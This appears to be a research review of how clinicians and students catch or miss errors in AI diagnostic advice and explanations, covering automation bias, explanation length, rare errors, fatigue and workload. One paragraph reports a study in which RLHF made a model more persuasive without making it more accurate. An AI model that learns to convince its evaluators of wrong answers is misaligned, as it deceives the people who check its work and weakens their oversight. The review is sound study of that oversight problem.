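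An invented case with two possible diagnoses shows how much the extra credit can lower a doctor's confidence. She is 70% sure of her own diagnosis, which is odds of 7 to 3, and the AI proposes the other one. By Bayes' theorem, the AI's disagreement multiplies the odds in favor of its diagnosis by μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the accuracy she credits it with. If she credits it with 73.4%, that factor is about 2.8, and her confidence in her own diagnosis falls to about 46%. If she credits it with 88.2%, the factor is about 7.5, and her confidence falls to about 24%. If she credits it with 79.2%, the students' average for explained advice that was wrong, her confidence falls to about 38%.

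If the doctor is still 46% confident in her own diagnosis, she has a good reason to order another test, but at 24% she may simply treat the patient for the AI's diagnosis. It is reasonable for her to lean slightly towards the AI at 46%, because an adviser who is right 73.4% of the time is a little more reliable than a doctor who is 70% sure.

Overestimating the AI's accuracy does more harm when a doctor is 80% sure of her own diagnosis. After the AI disagrees, she should still be 59% confident and keep her diagnosis, but if she believes the AI is 88.2% accurate, her confidence drops to 35% and she gives it up. In this two-diagnosis model, a doctor changes her mind whenever she is less sure of her own diagnosis than of the AI's accuracy. Believing the AI is 88.2% accurate when it is actually 73.4% accurate therefore reverses the decisions of doctors whose confidence lies between those two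 figures, all of whom should have kept their diagnoses.

A newer model than GPT-4o might be correct 88.2% of the time. Readers who estimated its accuracy at 88.2% would then be well calibrated on average, but they would still accept many of the wrong answers it gave.

### Why wrong answers come with good reasons

A language model can write a fluent explanation for whatever answer it has chosen. Khanna and colleagues therefore assume that its explanations are equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Graeber and colleagues, in which the explanations people gave each other favored the spread of accurate information. People tend to give richer explanations when they are right, so a listener can reasonably use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the answer is right. This habit misleads readers of AI text if explanations for wrong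 answers are as good as those for right ones.

The experiment only partly supports this account. The students rated correct advice about 9 points more accurate than wrong advice when they saw explanations, and about 8 points more accurate when they did not. They could apparently tell good advice from bad to a small extent, and explanations hardly changed that.

Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations did impair this ability. As evidence, they report that explanations made students revise their beliefs by 0.084 more after wrong advice but only 0.030 more after right advice, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4. But students who already favored the right drug had little to revise when the AI agreed with them, so the effect could be larger after wrong advice because students had more room to change their beliefs.

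The way developers train models may make wrong answers even more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had people judge a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs within a time limit. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that its work was correct, including when it was wrong. The study used older models, and the judges were not doctors. None of the medical experiments described here compares a model before and after RLHF, so they cannot show how much it contributes to doctors' mistakes.

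### Trials with deliberately flawed advice

The Wuhan participants were students answering exam questions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, describes a test of 44 qualified physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside conventional sources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice.

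The scores covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the second group may never have read it. Accuracy probably fell further among those who did.

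The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. The trial did not separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the effect of the reasons given for it.

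Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. The students had not begun their clinical training and worked through 25 cases from the US medical licensing examination, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Some saw correct AI explanations, some saw misleading ones and some saw none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

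Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit for such beginners. The Wuhan experiment, whose students had more training, found a benefit slightly larger than the harm. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Teng and colleagues tested 111 students in three groups, and a real benefit of a few percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

A very small experiment on insulin dosing completely isolates the effect of the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians an AI system's recommended doses, along with the ten factors that had most influenced each dose. For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but, without warning the clinicians, shuffled the factors and their effects so that the explanation contradicted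 medical knowledge. These explanations helped the clinicians less than sound ones had, and in some cases did harm.

He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the clinician's dose with the clinician's confidence, so the score cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for this result. Clinicians might have believed the nonsense and chosen a worse dose, or they might have recognized it as nonsense, kept the same dose, and sensibly become less confident.

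*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an earlier study of chest X-ray readings, points to a similar problem. The 85 doctors and medical students who took part relied too much on AI advice that came with a written explanation. An explanation full of mistakes hurt their performance when the AI's answer was right, and a correct explanation led them to agree with the AI when its answer was wrong.

### Explanations that give the fault away

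A faulty explanation can also be useful if it alerts the reader to a faulty answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in a 2023 *JAMA* study, though with a different kind of system from today's language models. They showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. One model relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and the explanations highlighted what it was using. According to the University of Michigan, the biased predictions seriously lowered the clinicians' performance, and the explanations did not restore it.

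The clinicians may have failed because they skipped the highlighting, because they didn't realize that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis, or because they realized this but trusted the model's answer anyway. To benefit from such an explanation, a reader has to reason about how the model works, which is a different skill from reading an X-ray.

Written reasoning did no better in a study of rare blood diseases. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu to diagnose five patients each from their admission records. Each physician made a diagnosis alone, then again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after reading the model's step-by-step reasoning. The list improved the physicians' average score, but the reasoning did not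 significantly improve it further.

When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the odds that a physician would fail to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. After the physician read the reasoning, the odds were 54 times as high. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, with confidence intervals running from about 6 or 7 to several thousand.

Yu and colleagues take these ratios as evidence that bad lists mislead physicians, but much of the effect could have arisen without anyone being misled. A physician who did not know the diagnosis and received a list without it had little chance of improving, even by ignoring the list. The study does show that reading the model's reasoning did not make up for a bad list.

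### How far seniority protects

Experienced specialists follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they still sometimes follow it. The clearest numbers come from a 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which also predates current systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

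| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases could not tell from their scores which of them would catch the software's errors.

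Correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the table's middle column, so each fall combines the loss of that help with any accuracy the wrong suggestions would take away from an unaided reader. Because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, the experiment cannot show how often a system that seldom fails would mislead radiologists.

Newer studies also find that less experienced doctors are more easily misled, though the doctors they test are usually still in training or recently out of it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents read breast images with cancer-risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates lowered the accuracy of early-stage residents, but advanced residents' accuracy stayed stable. In the insulin experiment, the junior clinicians,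 who had one to three years of experience, were also the most vulnerable to the shuffled explanations. However, each group had only four members, and the "senior" group had only about four to seven years of experience.

Greater experience could protect a doctor from wrong AI advice in two ways. Experienced doctors may be surer of their own diagnoses and so resist all advice, good or bad. They may also be better at recognizing bad advice. Only the second makes them good overseers, because a doctor who ignores the AI altogether gains nothing from its correct advice.

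Some results fit the simpler explanation. Neither the senior clinicians in the insulin study nor the blood specialists in Chengdu improved much with the AI's help, although both groups may have had little left to gain. The best evidence that experts can tell correct suggestions from wrong ones comes from an experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed images of eardrums with suggestions from an invented AI. The most experienced physicians improved significantly with the suggestions overall, and the wrong ones did not mislead them. The task used images and short suggestions, so it does not show how the same physicians would respond to a page of persuasive text.

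Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a 2026 dermatology study, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

Knowledge may not protect readers well if they lack confidence in it. Khanna and colleagues divided the students in their study by how often their first answers were right and by how sure they were. With explanations, students who were better than average but unsure of themselves, whom the paper calls "humble experts", lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right. Students who were worse than average but sure of themselves lost 3.7 points and gained 14.9. The Bayesian formula predicts part of this pattern, since people with weak initial opinions should change them more. But this analysis was exploratory, and the harm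 from explanations did not differ between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

### Noticing an error and overruling it

A doctor who gives the AI's wrong answer may never have doubted it, or she may have noticed that it conflicted with her own view and decided that the AI was more likely to be right. She may even have been convinced that the AI was wrong but gone along with it, perhaps because overruling it would have meant explaining herself to a colleague. Most of these trials recorded only the final answer, which is the same in all three cases.

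In the Wuhan experiment, students who started with the right drug and then switched to the AI's recommendation had most likely come to believe the AI. They had just written down their own probabilities when they saw it recommend something else, so they could hardly have missed the disagreement. They were also paid for accuracy and had no colleague to please. Something similar probably happened to the participants in the heart-sound experiment who gave up correct first answers. Participants in both experiments could fall back on their own answer, which a doctor who reads the AI's answer first may not have.

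Some residents reading breast images may have rated an image correctly and still chosen the wrong plan for the patient. Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct image ratings dropped less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop was not statistically significant. With 150 assessments of each kind, the difference between the two drops could also be due to chance.

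A doctor's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether she has noticed a problem. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by adding up the squares of the probabilities a student gave to the five drugs, so a student with no idea scores 0.2 and one who is certain scores 1. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised average confidence from 0.840 to 0.886. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, the confidence of students who had read misleading explanations did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

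Confidence can also rise without much gain in accuracy. In the main insulin study, which used sound explanations, adding the explanation to the recommended dose raised clinicians' average confidence from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. Their doses were also better than with the recommendation alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Asking people afterwards how the AI affected their thinking cannot replace recording the effect. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) did not reliably tell whether the AI had helped or harmed them. The physicians in Chengdu gave low ratings to lists that lacked the correct diagnosis, but they rated the lists after the researchers had revealed the answer.

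An experiment could separate the two failures by asking readers to mark every statement they believe is false and then make the decision. Unmarked errors would count as failures to notice, and marked errors that still shaped the decision as failures to overrule. The Chinese trainees who judged GPT-4o's examination answers marked errors but had no patient to treat, while the physicians in Pakistan made diagnoses without marking errors.

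## Why detection falls with length, difficulty and rare errors

A doctor with two minutes can check a short AI explanation line by line, but she has to leave most of a long one unchecked. She therefore catches a smaller share of the errors in the long one, even if she judges each statement equally well. Difficulty also lowers detection because it makes each statement harder to judge. When errors are rare, people miss more of them because they search less and want more evidence before they object.

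### Length and checking time

Suppose an explanation contains n statements, the doctor has T seconds to review it, and she needs t seconds to check one statement. She can check T/t statements, which is a share T/(nt) of the text, or all of it if she has time to spare. If she recognizes an error in a statement she checks with probability h, her chance of catching one error at a random place in the text is:

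h × min(1, T/(nt))

For example, if T is 120 seconds, t is 20 seconds and h is 0.8, she has time to check six statements. Her chance of catching the error is 80% in an explanation with 6 statements, 40% with 12 and 20% with 24.

A longer text also usually contains more errors. If every statement is equally likely to be wrong, the doctor catches as many errors on average in a long text as in a short one, because she checks six statements either way, and she misses all the extra errors. A text with 24 statements has four times as many errors as one with 6, but she misses 16 times as many.

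The model assumes that every statement takes equally long to check and that the doctor checks it either properly or not at all. It also assumes that her time and skill stay the same however long the text is, and that she picks statements without knowing where errors are likely. Real readers depart from all of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help them catch more errors.

The doctor could instead skim, spending 5 seconds on each of the 24 statements. If a 20-second check is equivalent to four independent 5-second glances, each glance has about a 33% chance of revealing an error, so skimming all the statements would catch more errors on average than checking six properly. Skimming could catch errors that clash with what she remembers about the patient, but not those she can find only by looking something up, because nobody can open and read a laboratory report in 5 seconds.

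Skilled readers can also check selectively. If six of the 24 statements are about drugs and doses and contain half of the errors, a doctor who checks those six has a 40% chance of catching a given error instead of 20%. But if she picks six with only a tenth of the errors, her chance falls to 8%.

Experienced clinicians seem to probe AI output more than beginners. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, recorded the screens of 12 clinicians who used AICare, a tool that charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. The nine senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, and the three juniors 0.6 times. The seniors also switched more often between the patient's history and current values, and interviews suggested that they looked hardest at borderline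 cases. These counts don't measure how many errors the clinicians found, and three juniors are too few to represent junior clinicians in general.

In a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people used different strategies to find faults in a model's written reasoning. One first judged whether the plan made sense, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. At least some of them were probably looking in the wrong place.

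Research on patent examiners gives some direct evidence that time per item matters. Examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much AI output people have to review, cites research showing that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since they had more experience than before, but a promotion may also change other things about the job.

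Long explanations can also tire readers, which the model leaves out. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people recruited online to rate explanations of answers to questions about overlapping events. One group of 25 read the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model known for long and wordy reasoning. The other three groups read summaries of under 100 words, explanations another model wrote afterwards, or short correct derivations generated by a program. On a five-point scale, the raw reasoning scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the other formats scored between 2.31 and 2.92. It scored 4.58 for frustration, about twice the others' scores.

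Bhambri and colleagues measured workload and how well people felt they could follow the reasoning, but did not ask anyone to find an error. Raw reasoning is also more disorganized than a summary, so length may not be the only cause of the strain.

Text that takes more effort to read does not necessarily mislead people more often. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Those who read full reasoning traces accepted 64.5% of answers, and those who read summaries accepted 58.5%. But the rate of false trust (accepting wrong answers) was almost the same, at 41.9% with full traces and 43.6% with summaries. Each format had only 25 participants, who judged eight answers each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

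Outside such experiments, length and difficulty are hard to separate because models write more about hard cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared people's decisions about offensive posts with those of reasoning models. In the 20% of cases where the models reasoned at greatest length, they agreed with people 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 75% to 95% where they reasoned least. If a hospital found more missed errors in long explanations, it could not tell whether length or difficulty was responsible. Unusual length might still help a busy reader decide which answers to check first.

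### Linked steps and missing knowledge

A doctor can check a list of laboratory values one line at a time and forget each line after checking it. When she checks an argument, she has to remember earlier steps, because the eighth step may be wrong only in light of the third. In the model above, difficulty both raises t and lowers h.

In the catheterization case, for example, the dye that doctors inject during the procedure can also injure the kidneys, but usually within days, and this patient fell ill after two weeks. To judge the AI's diagnosis, a doctor has to consider the procedure, the delay, the skin findings and the kidney injury together, and know how quickly each possible cause acts. If she doesn't know that, rereading the explanation won't help, because it doesn't include that information.

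Several participants in *When the Chain Breaks* could not trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself, branched off or revised an earlier step. Participants also had trouble testing individual steps. Some turned to web searches or their own knowledge, which takes extra time and only works for people who know what to search for.

Naito adds that AI text is hard to check because readers first have to work out whether each sentence is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, each of which calls for a different test. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature. Naito expects readers to have just as much of this sorting to do when models are more accurate, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much time it takes.

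### More explanation in breast imaging

The most relevant experiment with specialists gave clinicians more and more information about an AI's answer. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, recruited 28 American clinicians, including 17 radiologists and 5 oncologists. The clinicians classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant in five blocks of ten. They worked alone in the first block and saw the AI's answer in the second. The third block added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth added the location of the suspected tumor, and the fifth added a map of the areas where the AI was more and less confident.

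*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports how demanding and stressful the clinicians found each block. The accuracy figures below are the statistical model's estimates, and the last two columns show changes from the answer-only block on a five-point scale.

| What the AI showed | Accuracy | Mental demand | Stress |
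|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.6% | – | – |
| Answer and probabilities | 74.1% | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The same, with tumor location | 66.3% | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | −0.11 | +0.21 |

The clinicians did better with any version of the AI than without it, but they were about 7 percentage points less accurate with each of the two fullest displays than with the AI's answer alone. Both drops were statistically significant. With the fullest display, they also took longer to decide and found the AI's suggestions harder to understand.

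The ratings hardly support overload as an explanation. Mental demand did not change significantly at any level. The companion paper's discussion says that the fullest display increased mental demand, but the paper's estimate for that display is slightly lower than for the bare answer. Stress rose significantly only when the display first included the tumor's location.

A more serious problem is that every clinician went through the blocks in the same order, so the fullest displays always came last, when people may have been tired or bored. The images could also explain the drop of 7 points. That is less than one image in a block of ten, so one extra image on which the AI was wrong could have caused it.

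The experiment measured the accuracy of final diagnoses. If a clinician's agreement with the AI was above neutral, the researchers counted the AI's answer as her diagnosis, and if it was below neutral, she chose her own. The results combine images the AI got right with images it got wrong, so they cannot show whether the extra information made clinicians miss more of its mistakes or reject more of its correct answers. Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly less when they saw the fullest display, which is at least as consistent with rejecting more correct answers as with missing more mistakes.

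The companion paper also found that clinicians took longer, and trusted and agreed with the AI less, when its stated confidence was below 90%. The AI was probably less confident about harder images, so some of the extra time may be due to the difficulty of the images rather than the stated confidence.

### Lower workload without clearly better decisions

A good display can make a complicated case easier to handle. Zhu and colleagues had 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assess patients using AICare and using ordinary tables of records. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, their average fell from 47.5 with the tables to 41.6 with AICare. Their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant.

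The tool did not clearly change the clinicians' speed or accuracy. The 12 clinicians with usable recordings took about two minutes per case with or without it. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who were right 62.5% of the time without the tool and 72.5% with it. That difference could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The AI alone got 80% of the same ten test cases right.

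AICare mostly saved clinicians the work of piecing together a patient's history from rows of numbers. That may free attention for checking, but it may also make checking feel unnecessary. The study doesn't report how many errors clinicians caught, though in one reported case a clinician noticed that the tool's written advice mentioned a digestive disease when the record listed none. She could see the contradiction because the tool displayed the underlying value.

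In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring missed errors. They showed ten hospital clinicians in Pavia, Italy, ten cases each, with predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted. Each case came with three kinds of explanation: a network of probabilities, a ranking of the most influential facts and a decision tree. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be.

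They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, so they caught at most 28%. They could have done somewhat better than this suggests, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those admissions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more trusting. Everyone saw all three explanations, so the study cannot show whether clinicians would have checked more closely with fewer.

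### Confidence in one's own checking

People say they are less able to check difficult answers. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The table shows the share who said they could check whether a solution was correct.

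| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

In every survey, fewer people felt able to check complex problems than simple ones. The decline in confidence over time is less certain. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that growing reliance on AI may have contributed to it, but some participants joined or left between surveys, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Students made up 61% of participants in the third survey, up from 43% in the first, which could explain part of the decline.

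These figures measure confidence. Hümmer and colleagues state that they did not test anyone's ability to verify answers, but they did give participants four mathematical problems. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem (calculating 20% of 150) to 47.8% on the hardest (finding the most profitable plan under several constraints). In the third survey, 93.8% believed that the solution to the hardest problem was correct.

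The 93.8% and 47.8% figures probably describe different people, because only participants who had used ChatGPT for a problem rated its solution, whereas the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted an answer. The size of the gap is also in doubt. Hümmer and colleagues put it at 34.6 percentage points for the most complex problems, while *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), a separate report on the third survey, gives a maximum of 80.8 points. The study is therefore decent evidence that people feel less sure of their checking when problems get harder, but weak evidence about how many errors they miss.

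### Experiments on hard-to-find errors

To measure how complexity affects detection, researchers would have to give experts simpler and more complex explanations of the same cases, plant the same errors in both, and count how many the experts miss. Very few such experiments exist. The closest ones varied the type of error rather than the complexity of the text, and did not test clinicians.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted flaws in a model's reasoning and asked people whether they noticed anything wrong. Some types of flaw were easier to detect than others. People who agreed with the model's conclusion were less likely to examine its reasoning. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning.

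Subtle errors do more damage than obvious ones. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI advice for people reporting illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The wrong advice was either nearly right, applied a legal category too broadly, or was off-topic. Nearly right advice lowered users' accuracy the most, and off-topic advice lowered it the least.

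The same may be true in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis that shares most of its symptoms with the right one takes more knowledge to reject than an absurd one. If absurd errors disappear first as models improve, the remaining errors will be harder to find on average, and readers will catch a smaller share of them even if they read as carefully as before.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched displays for an object. They missed 7% of the objects when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

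Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among breast radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital in Boston. Real cases so outnumbered the test cases that cancers still made up only about 1% of the total. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

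The last two rows of the table apply the formulas for sensitivity and the criterion to the published error rates.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists could see most of the cancers they had missed. In the laboratory, all six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The main change was a stricter criterion in the clinic, where the radiologists wanted more evidence before they called a woman back. Their sensitivity may have been lower there too, but with only 100 test cases in the clinic, that difference could be due to chance.

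The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists had no other duties and no real patients. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on them, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. They could not run a test that varied only prevalence, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal images.

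Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the display before deciding that nothing is there, so they respond faster and miss more. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists suggest that over a third of missed cancers lie in areas the radiologist never looked at directly. The equivalent for someone reading AI text would be skimming an explanation because the last fifty were fine.

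Asking more people does not necessarily reduce missed errors if all of them have become reluctant to object. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label data for AI systems, pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses. But in one experiment, when 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and pooling more judgements no longer helped.

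Most of this research uses images, so the size of the effect for text is uncertain. If the effect carries over, tests with planted errors probably overstate how well readers catch errors. Half of the items in the test of Chinese trainees were faulty, as were 22% in the experiment with replies to patients. If only one draft in a hundred contains an error, a doctor may catch a smaller share of errors than readers did in those tests.

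More frequent errors do not guarantee closer checking either: in the heart-sound experiment, participants' final answers got worse as the AI failed more often.

### Long sessions

Attention may also fade over time. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace this idea to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. In later experiments, the psychologist Mackworth had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement.

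Reading an AI explanation differs from the tasks in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments disappear quickly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Text stays there too, so a reader whose mind wanders can reread a paragraph.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such drop among 360 breast-screening specialists in England, who read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected (sensitivity) did not fall as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

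The specialists chose when to take breaks, so they may have stopped when they felt tired. The results could also have been distorted if easier cases came later in a session. To account for this, the researchers used data in which two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders. Recalls and reading times fell as the reading went on, whichever order was used.

A smaller effect may still exist. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, correct detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. In both countries, readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall women as a session went on. Whether that reluctance makes them miss cancers depends on how readily they recalled women to begin with.

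These results suggest that experts can keep reviewing AI text carefully for an hour or two if they control their own pace. They don't show that a doctor can do the same between patients, with interruptions and a queue of unsigned notes.

### When fewer errors make up for weaker checking

A lower detection rate is not always bad for patients. If an AI system makes e errors in a given period and readers catch a share h of all of them, the number that remain is:

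e(1 − h)

Suppose the AI makes 100 errors a month and doctors catch 60%, which leaves 40. A better model then makes only 30, but doctors find errors so rarely that they stop looking and catch none, so 30 remain, fewer than before. If doctors start by catching 60% of errors and the volume of output stays the same, cutting the error rate by a factor of more than 2.5 (1/0.4) leaves fewer errors even if doctors then catch none.

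A modest decline in detection matters more when readers start out very good. If the share of missed errors rose from 12% to 30%, as it did for cancers in the study by Evans and colleagues, 2.5 times as many errors would remain if the AI made as many as before. For patients to be better off, the AI would have to cut its errors by more than 60%.

The formula counts all errors equally. If a new model eliminates misspelled drug names but keeps confusing similar diseases, the remaining errors may be fewer but do more harm. Doctors who have stopped checking also won't catch the additional errors if the system suddenly gets worse, for instance after a software update. In the example above, if the old error rate returned, harmful errors would rise from 30 a month to 100, compared with 40 when the doctors still checked.

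### Growing volume

AI can also increase how much people have to review, because it makes text easy to produce. Naito describes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly.

In the example with 100 errors a month, suppose the number of AI outputs doubles when the doctors are already working at full capacity. The AI now makes 200 errors a month. If the doctors check half of the outputs as carefully as before and leave the rest unchecked, they still catch 60 errors, so 140 remain instead of 40. The hospital may not notice, because it knows only about the errors its doctors catch, and that number has not changed.

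Models also have to improve more as volume grows. If doctors stop catching errors altogether, the AI's error rate has to fall more than 2.5-fold before patients are better off, or more than fivefold if the volume also doubles.

Naito gives several signs that submissions are already increasing where anyone can submit material. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background.

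Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to data from a real institution.

Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from this argument, because the number of patients limits the volume and the hospital can control that volume. But a hospital can produce more text without treating more patients, for example if software drafts a long note, a letter to the family doctor and a summary for the patient after every visit. If the doctor gets no extra time to read them, she gives each statement less attention, as with a single longer explanation.

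## Which forms of explanation help readers find mistakes

A doctor with little time will catch more errors if she can check each statement quickly, which depends partly on the form of the explanation. She can compare a bare diagnosis only with her own opinion. Step-by-step reasoning gives her findings to look for in the scan or the chart, a heat map marks a place in an image, and a quoted passage shows what the source document says. But most experiments have measured final accuracy, trust or workload, and few have counted the errors that readers find with each form.

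### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

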